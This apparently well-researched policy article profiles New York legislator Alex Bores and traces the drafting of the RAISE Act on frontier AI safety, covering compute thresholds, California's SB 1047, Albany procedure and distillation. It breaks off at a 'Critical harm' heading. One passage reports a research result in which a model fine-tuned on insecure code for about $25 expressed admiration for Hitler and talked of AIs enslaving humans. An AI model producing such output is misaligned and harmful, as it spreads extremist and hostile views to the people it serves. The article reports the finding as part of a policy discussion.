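# Alex Bores's technical background and his authorship of New York's RAISE Act

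## Background: frontier AI bills and how New York makes law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety practices of companies that build the most capable AI models. Its main author, Alex Bores, is a Democratic member of the State Assembly from the East Side of Manhattan. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked at the data-analysis company Palantir for almost five years. Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator from Brooklyn, wrote the bill with Bores and sponsored it in the Senate. Both houses passed it on June 12, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, could then sign it, veto it or negotiate changes. She signed it that December, after the sponsors had agreed to rewrite much of it, modeling it on a California law, SB 53. The rewritten law was expected to take effect on January 1, 2027.

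### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most definitions compare a model with others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group, counts a model as frontier in its database *Data on AI Models* if it ranks in the top ten by training compute on the day of its release. These definitions suit researchers better than legislators, because a company needs to know whether a law will apply to a model before building it, and it cannot know then how the model will compare with its rivals' models.

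So lawmakers turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters, and every adjustment requires additions and multiplications. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed.

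The legal threshold in New York is more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, over a whole training run. Press accounts have sometimes mistakenly given the figure as operations per second. At the A100's rated speed, 10^26 operations would take roughly 40,000 chips three months, and real training runs fall short of that speed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 operations with a standard laptop running for 30 million years, so the New York threshold would take the laptop about three million years. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold.

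The argument for using training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a measure of danger rests on what researchers call scaling laws. As compute increases, a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way and its abilities tend to improve. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they malfunction. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and that an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets. They also note that because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms. They still consider compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and would base the safeguards a model needs on tests of that model.

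Governments had used training compute as a threshold before Bores did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its provider.

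The proxy has weakened since then. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the first and largest training run, partly because later refinement usually added about 1% to the total. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points to the growing weight of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and of the computation a model uses while it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate computation at the time of use, argues that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many times. It found no threshold law that imposes any duty based on this computation. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pre-training compute than the model before it, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Transformer.

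A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model above 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, a month before Bores introduced his bill. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario and 80 in the high one) and over 200 by 2030. One company may own several of these models, but a threshold that covered only the very largest training runs in March 2025 was still likely to cover a good deal more by the time the law took effect.

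### The voluntary commitments

Companies had already made non-binding promises to do some of what the RAISE Act would require. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September.

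The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The first is red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it could do, including helping with biological, chemical or radiological weapons and with hacking. Others include protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief would need to run the model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publicly reporting each significant new model's abilities and limits. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market. The companies meant the promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

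A second round followed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that sixteen organizations, now including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. Each would name the level of risk it considered intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The Seoul text is a closer precedent for the RAISE Act than the White House one, since the bill mainly required a written safety plan. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of companies that have published such documents, includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

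*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well the companies kept their commitments, based on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%. According to the study, some of the uncertainty came from vague wording, which often left it unclear what a company had to do, and nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises. A low score may therefore mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little. Either reading helps the case for a statute. In *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores said that the safety protocols in his bill were largely "in line with commitments that they already made".

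### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, was the first serious attempt to turn such promises into state law. It applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. It also covered modified versions on which another party had spent $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to run safety tests, send their safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to shut down models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing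 power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

People disagreed about how burdensome these requirements were. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, saw a threat of liability. Musk supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman, warned of damage to innovation. The California State Assembly passed it 49–15 in late August 2024.

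Much of the fight was about the threshold. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 operations, as SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* recounts. Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute to measure risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, thought the measure was becoming outdated as developers did more with smaller models. Wiener replied that the threshold exempted models that testing had already shown could not cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute backed the bill, conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing.

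Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even for trivial tasks, without considering where they were used or whether they handled sensitive data or critical decisions. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act.

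These objections were hard to satisfy together in the next bill. Newsom complained that the earlier bill covered only big models, while investors complained that it would hurt small companies. Dropping the size threshold to satisfy Newsom would have brought start-ups under the law. Bores mostly addressed the investors' complaint. In the podcast interview, he recalled the objection that earlier regulation would sweep in start-ups and explained that he had set his spending threshold to avoid this. The National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) points out that his bill also had no shutdown requirement and no liability for firms that merely build a product on someone else's frontier model. He only partly addressed Newsom's worry about smaller models, with a clause on models trained to imitate larger ones.

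### From bill to law in Albany

Every two years, New York voters elect the whole state legislature, a 150-member Assembly and a 63-member Senate. Sponsors usually introduce the same text in both houses at the same time, as "same-as" bills. The RAISE Act was A6453 in the Assembly and S6953 in the Senate. Each bill goes to a committee, which can send it to the full house, amend it or hold it. Every amended version gets a new letter, so S6953-B is the text after its second amendment. A bill must then wait three session days before a vote, unless the governor requests a faster vote with a "message of necessity". Both houses must pass identical text before a bill can go to the governor, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. After one house passes its version, the other normally substitutes that version for its own.

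Legislative sessions run from roughly January to June, and a bill that doesn't pass in the first year of the two-year term carries over to the second. Bores introduced the RAISE Act in a first year, so failing to pass in June 2025 would only have delayed it.

The governor's deadline for acting on a bill passed in June starts only when the bill reaches her. During the session she has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and it becomes law if she does neither. Once the legislature has adjourned for the year she has thirty days, and if she does nothing the bill dies, which is known as a pocket veto. The state constitution sets no deadline for the legislature to send her a bill, however. By a long-standing informal agreement, the governor calls for bills in small batches when she is ready to act, as the watchdog group Reinvent Albany's *The Bill Passed* explains. The easy ones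 go first and the most contentious last, sometimes on New Year's Eve.

How soon a bill reaches the governor depends partly on which house passes it first. Under Assembly rules, a bill that the Assembly passes first must go to the governor within 45 days if it clears the Senate in June. If the Senate passes it first, the Senate sponsor can ask to hold it, and usually does so until the governor calls for it. The Senate passed the RAISE Act first, according to *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Hochul could therefore take until the end of December, which gave lobbyists more than six months to reach her. MultiState cites the precedent of a ban on non-compete agreements, which lawmakers passed in June 2023. Hochul called for it on December 22 and vetoed it. By Bores's rough count, the legislature sends the governor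 800 bills a year and she signs about 600. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

Instead of vetoing a bill or simply signing it, a New York governor can negotiate a chapter amendment. The governor signs the bill as it stands, and in return the legislature agrees to pass a second bill in the next session that changes the first. The name comes from the fact that every signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives an invented example. The legislature cuts the limit on campaign donations from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the cut but wants to avoid the headlines a veto would bring, so she signs, and a few months later a second law sets the limit at $12,000. Chapter amendments range from correcting a wrong section number to removing most of what the legislature passed.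 Hochul has used them more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one bill in seven, according to MultiState.

The governor, the leaders of the two houses, the bill's sponsors and their staffs bargain in private. A sponsor who knows the subject well thus has a say in the rewrite, but the governor can still veto the whole bill during the talks. The agreement is informal and has no legal force, although Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which anyone had blocked the second bill. Until the governor signs that second bill, usually between January and March, the original text is the law. On December 19, 2025, Hochul therefore signed the bill as passed in June. The amendments meant to replace most of it reached the legislature only in January 2026, as A9449 and S8828.

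## Before 2023: Bores's education, Palantir and start-up work

Bores worked in politics before he worked in technology. He grew up on the Upper East Side, and in 2008 and 2009 he handled constituents' problems for City Council member Jessica Lappin. He finished his first degree, in industrial and labor relations, at Cornell University in 2013. He came from a union family, and at the age of eight he joined his father, who worked in television sports production, on a picket line after ABC locked out the union's members in a dispute over health care. At Cornell he campaigned against sweatshops, according to *One-time Exec at Controversial Tech Giant Enters Dem Assembly Race*, a March 2022 profile on the neighborhood news site East Side Feed. He also won a seat on the university's board of trustees.

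He then spent about a year as a consultant at Cornerstone Research, which prepares economic and financial analysis for lawsuits. In November 2014, at 24 and without a computer science degree, he joined Palantir as a data scientist. Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores* dates his master's in computer science from the Georgia Institute of Technology to 2020, the year after he left Palantir. He later campaigned on the degree, which included a specialization in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

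### Palantir's software and his part in it

Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded Palantir, with early help from the CIA, to find patterns in very large collections of data. Its customers usually have plenty of data, but in a form that is hard to use. An agency might keep names in one database, payments in a second and scanned letters in a third, with nothing linking the records about the same person.

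Palantir's remedy is what it calls an ontology, a model of the kinds of thing the customer cares about, such as people, firms and bank accounts, and how they can be connected. The software turns records into objects in that model and links related ones. An investigator who opens a person's entry can then move to that person's accounts and associates without writing a database query. Palantir's *Back-End Application Overview* (2017), a help page for administrators, also lists fine-grained access control and a database that tracks revisions among the main features. The company's Foundry product has a similar design with AI tools on top, according to Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* (2026).

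In The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), an interview with a panel of journalists, Bores said he had no grand goal at 24. He joined Palantir because Barack Obama was president, he believed government could be a force for good, and Palantir's leader was saying loudly that the company existed to make government work.

Much of his work was for the Justice Department. He helped it pursue "pill mills", which supply opioids with little medical justification, and big banks for their part in the Great Recession. He also worked with the Department of Veterans Affairs on hospital staffing and supplies and, alongside another contractor, with the Centers for Disease Control on tracking epidemics. After Chinese hackers obtained millions of security-clearance records, including his own, he built software to help the government defend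 itself against such attacks. He has said he held a top secret clearance.

Nearly all of this account comes from Bores himself, and it is hard to tell how much he or Palantir contributed to each result. For instance, he says the bank cases recovered $20 billion for taxpayers, but that is a total for the government's cases, and he has not said how much of it the software helped to find.

Bores's job titles at Palantir suggest that he did less programming over time. He went from data scientist to project lead, then enterprise lead, then US government lead. He held the last title for his final two years there and focused on strategic partnerships, which included working with other companies to get agencies better prices. City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026), the fullest account of this period, reports that he was one of a few people running the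 company's federal business when he left in March 2019. He had been there for four years and four months, which he usually describes as almost five years.

### The two patents

In a post archived by the University of Pittsburgh, Bores listed two patents, his master's degree and nearly a decade in tech as reasons why the AI industry might not want him regulating it. Patent Leaderboard's *Alexander Bores* lists the patents as US 11210349, granted in December 2021, and US 11636162, granted in April 2023. Palantir owns both, and they have the same title.

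They concern a way of searching huge collections of documents quickly. An index, like the one in a book, lets a computer search fast, but it goes out of date whenever somebody edits a document or adds a tag, and rebuilding it for millions of documents is slow.

Palantir's *Multi-Database Document Search System Architecture* (2022), the application for the second patent, describes a system that avoids this problem by using two databases. The first holds the objects and links the software has made from the documents, and is indexed. The second logs changes made since the index was last built. When a user opens a document, the software looks up its links in the index and then checks the log for anything newer, so the results are both quick and current. From time to time, the software writes the logged changes into the first database and rebuilds the index. Lawyers and investigators need this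 kind of tool when they read through a company's emails and mark the ones that matter to a case.

Palantir filed the first patent application in August 2018, while Bores worked there, and named him among 17 inventors on the second. The second patent is a "continuation" of the first, meaning it uses the same technical description to claim further legal protection. Bores can fairly say that he has two patents, but they cover one system, and he shares credit for it with 16 colleagues. The claims in the second application concern databases and indexes, and none depends on machine learning. The patents are good evidence that he worked on serious data engineering, but they have little bearing on whether he understands how a large language model behaves.

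### The ICE contract and his departure

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already a Palantir customer when Bores joined the company. Palantir's main system for the agency is Investigative Case Management. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker advocacy group, says the system gives every ICE agent access to a network of government and private databases (AFSC, 2026). A person's profile can combine immigration and job history, biometric data, location, financial activity and license plate numbers, along with social media profiles and family relationships from commercial data brokers. By AFSC's count, ICE awarded Palantir contracts worth more than $287 million between 2011 and 2026.

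Some of the work that has made Palantir notorious came after Bores left. The company's $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a platform for tracking immigrants' movements, dates from 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported.

During Bores's time at Palantir, the argument over its work with ICE was largely about which part of the agency used its software. Homeland Security Investigations concentrates on trafficking and terrorism, while Enforcement and Removal Operations carries out deportations. Early in Donald Trump's first term, Palantir said that it worked with the investigations division and would not work with the deportation division. In 2017 The Intercept reported that the deportation division was also using the company's case management system. People inside and outside Palantir began calling on it to drop the contract, and hundreds of employees reportedly signed a petition.

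Bores says he never worked on Palantir's ICE contract, a denial that City & State (2026) repeated in its coverage of a super PAC's attack ad about his time at the company. He told East Side Feed in 2022 that he had objected internally and had quit because Palantir renewed the contract without the safeguards he had recommended. His campaign spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, told City & State in January 2026 that he made plans to leave once it was clear that Palantir would let the deportation division use its software. She said he passed up an offer of stock options and refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement. She also said that he had turned down a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he was working on.

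The dates fit Cass's version better than Bores's own. Bores left in March 2019, and ICE renewed the contract that August. Cass says Bores had expected the renewal. That is plausible, since a company can decide to renew a contract months before anyone signs it, but it means he resigned over a renewal he expected, not one already signed. He also already had his next job, and he had stayed for about two years after the contract became a public controversy, moving up in the federal business during that time. The only internal objections he described to City & State were conversations with colleagues. None of this contradicts his statement that he kept away from the ICE work, but it does make his resignation look less abrupt than it sounds in a campaign speech.

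In February 2026 Bloomberg News reported conflicting accounts of how Bores left Palantir. The Bloomberg Law headline, *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026), refers to an allegation, not a finding. Bores disputed the reporting on his departure and maintained that he had quit over the ICE contract.

### Merlon, Promise and side projects

He had lined up a job at Merlon Intelligence, a start-up that used AI to help banks detect money laundering. He ran its commercial division and was acting general manager for a time. According to Cass, the company, which has since closed, had no government contracts.

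In 2020 he moved to Promise, a start-up that works with local governments and utilities to offer people relief and interest-free payment plans for their bills. He was its head of customer success and data, and later president of its transportation and tax practice. During the pandemic he worked with four states on relief programs that kept people's heat and water on. He gives the number helped as 50,000 people in East Side Feed, but as 50,000 families in his answers to Ballotpedia.

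Bores also worked on two smaller projects before he was elected. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, he co-founded Foresight Partners, a nonprofit that trained political campaigns in cybersecurity. As a Democratic district leader, an unpaid party post, he wrote the code that put the Roosevelt Island tram's schedule into online maps. This software is modest, but it is one of the few pieces he describes as his own work.

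### How much of an AI expert?

Bores has described his technical experience fairly carefully, at least when interviewers have asked directly. In City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations*, he said that he had helped to develop and deploy early versions of the technology, "not anything like what we're on the frontier of now". That matches the record. He had formal training in machine learning and had spent years deploying data systems in large, cautious institutions, but he had not researched frontier models or worked for a company that trains them. He finished his degree more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

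In the same interview, he also claimed to know how technology companies think, how their internal processes run and what their economic incentives are, which is probably more relevant to writing a law. He added that he had seen rules written so that nobody could comply with them. Working between software engineers and government agencies is a good way to learn this, but it probably taught him less about how likely a model is to help somebody make a biological weapon. On questions like that, he would depend on other people's research, much as any well-informed legislator would.

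Bores was less careful when campaigning. Saltonstall (2026), in *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS*, quotes him as saying that nobody else in Congress would bring his knowledge of tech and AI, which is hard to test. In May 2026 he made a narrower claim that is at least possible to check, telling The New York Editorial Board that he would be the second Democrat with a computer science degree ever elected to Congress.

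The best-known claim about Bores's computer science degree is that it made him the first, or the only, Democrat in New York state government to have one. As a candidate in 2022, he told Ballotpedia that he would be the first Democrat in Albany with a degree in computer science. Our Town's *Alex Bores Plans to Tackle Politics Like He’s Tackled Tech* (2022), a local newspaper profile, changed this to "the only Democrat". Both could have been true when he took office, but "only" has since become outdated. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced him in 2025 as the only such Democrat in state government, Bores corrected him, saying that he had been the first and was happy to no longer be the only one.

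The older wording is still in use. *Alex Bores*, a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, calls him the only New York Democrat in elected office with the degree. That claim covers city councils and Congress as well as state government, so it goes further than anything he said on the podcast. Global Data Innovation's *Hon. Alex Bores* makes the narrower claim that he was the first Democrat in state government with the degree. This also seems to rest on his own word, and it leaves open whether a Republican with the degree served before him.

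### The 2022 Assembly race

In December 2021 Dan Quart, who had represented the 73rd Assembly District for a decade, announced that he would not run again. The district covers much of the East Side, and Bores had lived in the area for most of his life. He entered the race in the first week of March 2022 and by mid-month had raised more than $83,000 for the primary, the most of any candidate excluding personal loans.

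His main issues were schools, subways, renewable energy and affordable housing, not AI. The closest he came to proposing technology regulation was calling for a digital privacy law like those of California and Virginia, which would let customers find out how companies share their data and have it deleted. He later told City & State that when he mentioned being the first Democrat with a degree in his field, people often replied "So what?", but that nobody had said that to him since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

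His technical background did help him with people who follow state government closely. Citizens Union, a group that campaigns for cleaner government, noted in its 2022 *Voters Guide* his focus on using technology well in state government and praised his "creative and well-informed solutions" on redistricting and ethics oversight.

Bores narrowly won the June 28 primary with 3,207 of about 11,200 votes, or 28.6%. Adam Roberts, a member of the Democratic state committee, finished 439 votes behind with 24.7%. Russell Squire, a lawyer who chaired the local community board, and Kellie Leeson, an activist who had worked in refugee aid, each took about a fifth of the vote. The district was so heavily Democratic that the primary effectively decided the seat, and in November Bores beat the Republican, David Casavis, with 73.7%.

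Bores has explained his change of career consistently. Run for Something's *Alex Bores* (2022), an endorsement from a group that backs first-time candidates, presented him as an engineer who was tired of hearing that politics did not work. He told Our Town that he wanted to improve state government "from the inside". He said on The Cognitive Revolution that he had always been "downstream of policy", often trying to fix it with technology, and that the Assembly was a chance to go upstream and design policy properly. The timing had more to do with Quart's retirement. In one of the conversations that persuaded him to run, he was advised that he could quit after two or four years if he was ineffective or unhappy, but that he could not choose when the seat would next be open.

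## 2023 to March 2025: drafting the bill, and what it required

Bores joined the Assembly in January 2023, and some of his early bills dealt with problems he knew from the technology industry. He pushed state agencies to adopt cloud computing, which means renting computing power from a provider, so they could deliver services faster. He also targeted employment contracts that gave a company the rights to whatever an employee invented, even on the employee's own time and unrelated to the job. Bores thought these contracts discouraged people from founding start-ups.

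He copied the employment bill from a California law. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the industry ended up supporting it, even though it restricted employers, because companies already following the California rule would have no extra work. He took the same approach to some of his AI bills, saying he knew from his time in tech that complying with one standard is much easier than complying with several.

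By March 2025, Bores had about eight AI bills among his priorities for the session. He told City & State that month that he sorted such bills by whether the sponsor was optimistic or pessimistic about AI, whether the concern was near-term or long-term, and whether the bill covered one use of AI or AI in general. He said most state bills were pessimistic and near-term, including his own consumer protection bill. He had based that bill on a Colorado law, and it covered AI used in decisions with serious consequences for consumers. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, AI output was a "substantial factor" in such a decision if it helped somebody make the decision and could change the result.

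Another bill would have made developers of major AI systems disclose the types of data that went into them, including copyrighted work and personal information. A bill on people's rights over their name, image and likeness followed OpenAI's release of a voice that sounded much like the actor Scarlett Johansson's. Bores was also working on legal protection for companies that test whether their own models will produce child sexual abuse material.

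Two more bills promoted C2PA, a free industry standard that attaches a record of origin to an image, video or sound file. Bores preferred proving that files are real to trying to detect fakes. The standard only works if almost everyone uses it, and he put the necessary share at 90 to 95%, at which point people would instantly distrust a file without the record. He said he met a surprising amount of resistance from the industry that had developed the standard.

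Only two of his bills, the RAISE Act and a liability bill, were mainly about the long term. The liability bill would have made developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Bores described it to City & State as covering "anything that goes wrong", but the text he introduced on June 9, 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding artificial intelligence act* (2025), was much narrower. It covered only injuries to people who were not using the model, and only if the model did something that would be negligence, a deliberate wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. It also applied only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. A developer could avoid strict liability by proving that the model had met the standard of care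 for a person doing the same work.

Keeping liability in a separate bill probably helped the RAISE Act. Liability had been among the most controversial parts of California's SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### How he drafted it

In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), Bores dated his first draft to August 2024. He sent it to the major AI developers, who suggested changes. He sent out a second version in December, received more suggestions, and published the bill in March. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that each version went to five or six labs and that the text had been circulating since "probably July, August".

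If those dates are right, he started before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September, so the first New York draft could respond to the public argument about that bill but not to the veto. The December draft could take account of both, as well as local industry's views. In October, the trade group Tech:NYC's *What New York Can Learn from California’s AI Safety Bill Failure* had called the requirement for a kill switch, a way of shutting a model down, "extremely burdensome to incorporate". The group thought the requirement showed that regulators misunderstood the technology.

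Journalists confirm part of this account. MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces*, from January 2025, describes an unpublished draft that its reporter had seen. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, published the week Bores introduced the bill, describes another draft and his memo explaining it. The drafting number on the printed bill ends in 07-5, and the number on the version that passed in June ends in 15-5. The middle digits probably count drafts, which would mean the bill went through several before it was introduced.

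Bores is the only source for his exchanges with the labs and for how much feedback he accepted. He said he accepted about 95% of the public criticisms of SB 1047 and about 90% of the labs' suggestions. He did not name the labs or list the suggestions he rejected.

The bill's text gives some support to the claim that Bores accepted 95% of the public criticisms of SB 1047, though the figure depends heavily on how one counts them. He left out the kill switch, the new state board and the public computing cluster that SB 1047 would have created, and he exempted universities. But he kept the training-compute threshold, which critics had attacked at least as hard. Hugging Face, which had opposed SB 1047, told MIT Technology Review that regulation should focus on specific applications of AI instead of broad categories of model, and Bores's bill did the opposite.

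Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said that a focus on catastrophes from the most advanced models overlooked workplace surveillance, injuries to workers whose pace an algorithm sets, and the strain that data centers put on power grids. Bores answered that he had other bills for present-day harms. In his memo accompanying the RAISE Act, he wrote that this bill was only meant to lower the odds that AI "kills us all", on purpose or by accident. According to Pluribus News, the memo cited a survey in which between a third and a half of top AI researchers saw a 10% chance of AI imperiling humanity. It also compared the required safety plan to the plans the state expects of daycare centers.

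### Who the bill covered

The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was introduced in the New York State Assembly on March 5, and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on March 27. As introduced, the Assembly bill is seven pages long, about half the length Bores guessed on the podcast.

A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and had a "compute cost" of more than $100 million. It also counted if a developer produced it by knowledge distillation from a model that met both thresholds. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one, for instance by collecting the larger model's answers to many questions and training the smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model can have similar abilities at a fraction of the cost.

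The bill measured compute cost at average US cloud prices when training began, whatever the developer had paid. This kept a company that owned its chips from reporting a lower cost than one that rented them. It also meant that as computing got cheaper, more models would pass the operations test but fail the cost test, and the bill covered only models that passed both. At the rated speed of the A100, the older Nvidia chip in Heim and Koessler's example, the threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 88 million chip-hours. A model just over that threshold would cost $100 million if the chip rented for about $1.13 an hour. Real training runs take longer, so in practice a lower rental price would be enough to reach $100 million.

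In January, Bores told MIT Technology Review, "We're not talking about any model that exists right now". That was probably out of date by the time he introduced the bill, because Grok-3 had passed the operations threshold in February.

Bores repeatedly misdescribed this threshold as 10^26 "parameters" in the podcast interview, which The Cognitive Revolution published on May 20, 2025. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, whereas the bill counted training operations. Storing 10^26 parameters at one byte each would take 100 trillion one-terabyte drives, so no model would have reached such a threshold. The transcript has other errors, but he used the word too often for this to look like a transcription mistake. The slip is odd given his training, but it didn't affect the law, because every written version of the bill used the correct unit.

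The bill's duties applied only to large developers, defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model with a compute cost of more than $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. Any company with a model that qualified under the compute route automatically met both conditions, so the $100 million total mattered only to companies that relied on distillation.

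| What the company trained | Most expensive frontier model | Total spent on frontier models | Large developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model using 2 × 10^26 operations | $120 million | $120 million | Yes |
| Twenty distilled models at exactly $5 million each | $5 million | $100 million | No |
| Twenty distilled models at $5.1 million each | $5.1 million | $102 million | Yes |
| One distilled model at $5 million, with $40 million spent on other distilled models costing less | $5 million | $45 million | No |

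Bores's example of a company that would qualify was one with twenty models at $5 million each. Strictly, it would fall just short, because the text required a model costing more than $5 million and a total over $100 million. This makes no practical difference, as no company's costs would exactly equal those amounts.

Bores said on the podcast that a distilled model counted as a frontier model only if the distillation cost at least $5 million. In the introduced bill, however, the $5 million figure was part of the definition of a large developer, and a distilled model counted as a frontier model whatever it cost. A large developer that spent $50,000 on a small distilled version of its main model would have had all the same duties before releasing it. The bill as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), moved the $5 million minimum into the definition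 of a frontier model, which matched Bores's description.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that most work on AI models costs far less than these sums. He had played a small part in a research project that fine-tuned an OpenAI model, meaning that it trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The fine-tuning cost about $25, and the resulting model expressed admiration for Hitler and talked of AIs enslaving humans. Labenz meant this as reassurance that hobbyists and start-ups could do as they liked, but it also suggests that the cost of changing a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Bores dealt with this risk by requiring the original developer to consider how others might modify its model, and placed no requirements on the people making cheap modifications.

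### The distillation clause and DeepSeek

Bores said he wrote the distillation clause largely in response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. He did not want a law that covered companies that built a model first but missed those that copied it, especially overseas companies.

Bores may have added the distillation clause late. MIT Technology Review's account of the draft it saw in January defines a covered model by compute and does not mention distillation. Pluribus News also left the clause out in March, so the omission is weak evidence. But DeepSeek became famous only after the December round of comments, and the labs may well not have seen the clause in either draft he sent them.

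On the podcast, he said the bill would not cover DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the company's breakthrough, because DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's o1, which had not itself taken 10^26 operations to train. He stated the part about o1 as fact and gave no evidence for it. His conclusion holds without it, because V3 came out in December 2024, before any model on Epoch AI's list had passed 10^26 operations, so DeepSeek could not have distilled a frontier model in the bill's sense.

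Bores's claim that a future version of DeepSeek would have to meet all the requirements was weaker. Labenz recalled that DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, which is just above the bill's $5 million floor and may explain why Bores chose that floor. But the bill also required a company to have spent $100 million in total on frontier models, and its other research didn't count. A company that distilled frontier models for $6 million each would have to train 17 of them before the bill applied. The clause was therefore more likely to cover a rich company that had switched to distillation than the low-budget newcomer that had prompted it.

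The definition of distillation was also limited to "supervised" techniques, in which a model learns from examples of the right answer, and to training that produced a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. If a company distilled a frontier model and somebody else then distilled the result, the definition did not cover the third model. An outsider who trained a model on the answers of another company's model might not know whether that company's model had passed 10^26 operations and $100 million, since developers often keep such figures secret.

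Still, this clause probably owes more to Bores's technical background than any other in the bill. A legislator who knew only the arguments over SB 1047 could have copied its compute threshold. But Bores noticed within weeks that a new technique for building models could get around that threshold, and he had a definition of the technique in the bill by March.

### Critical harm

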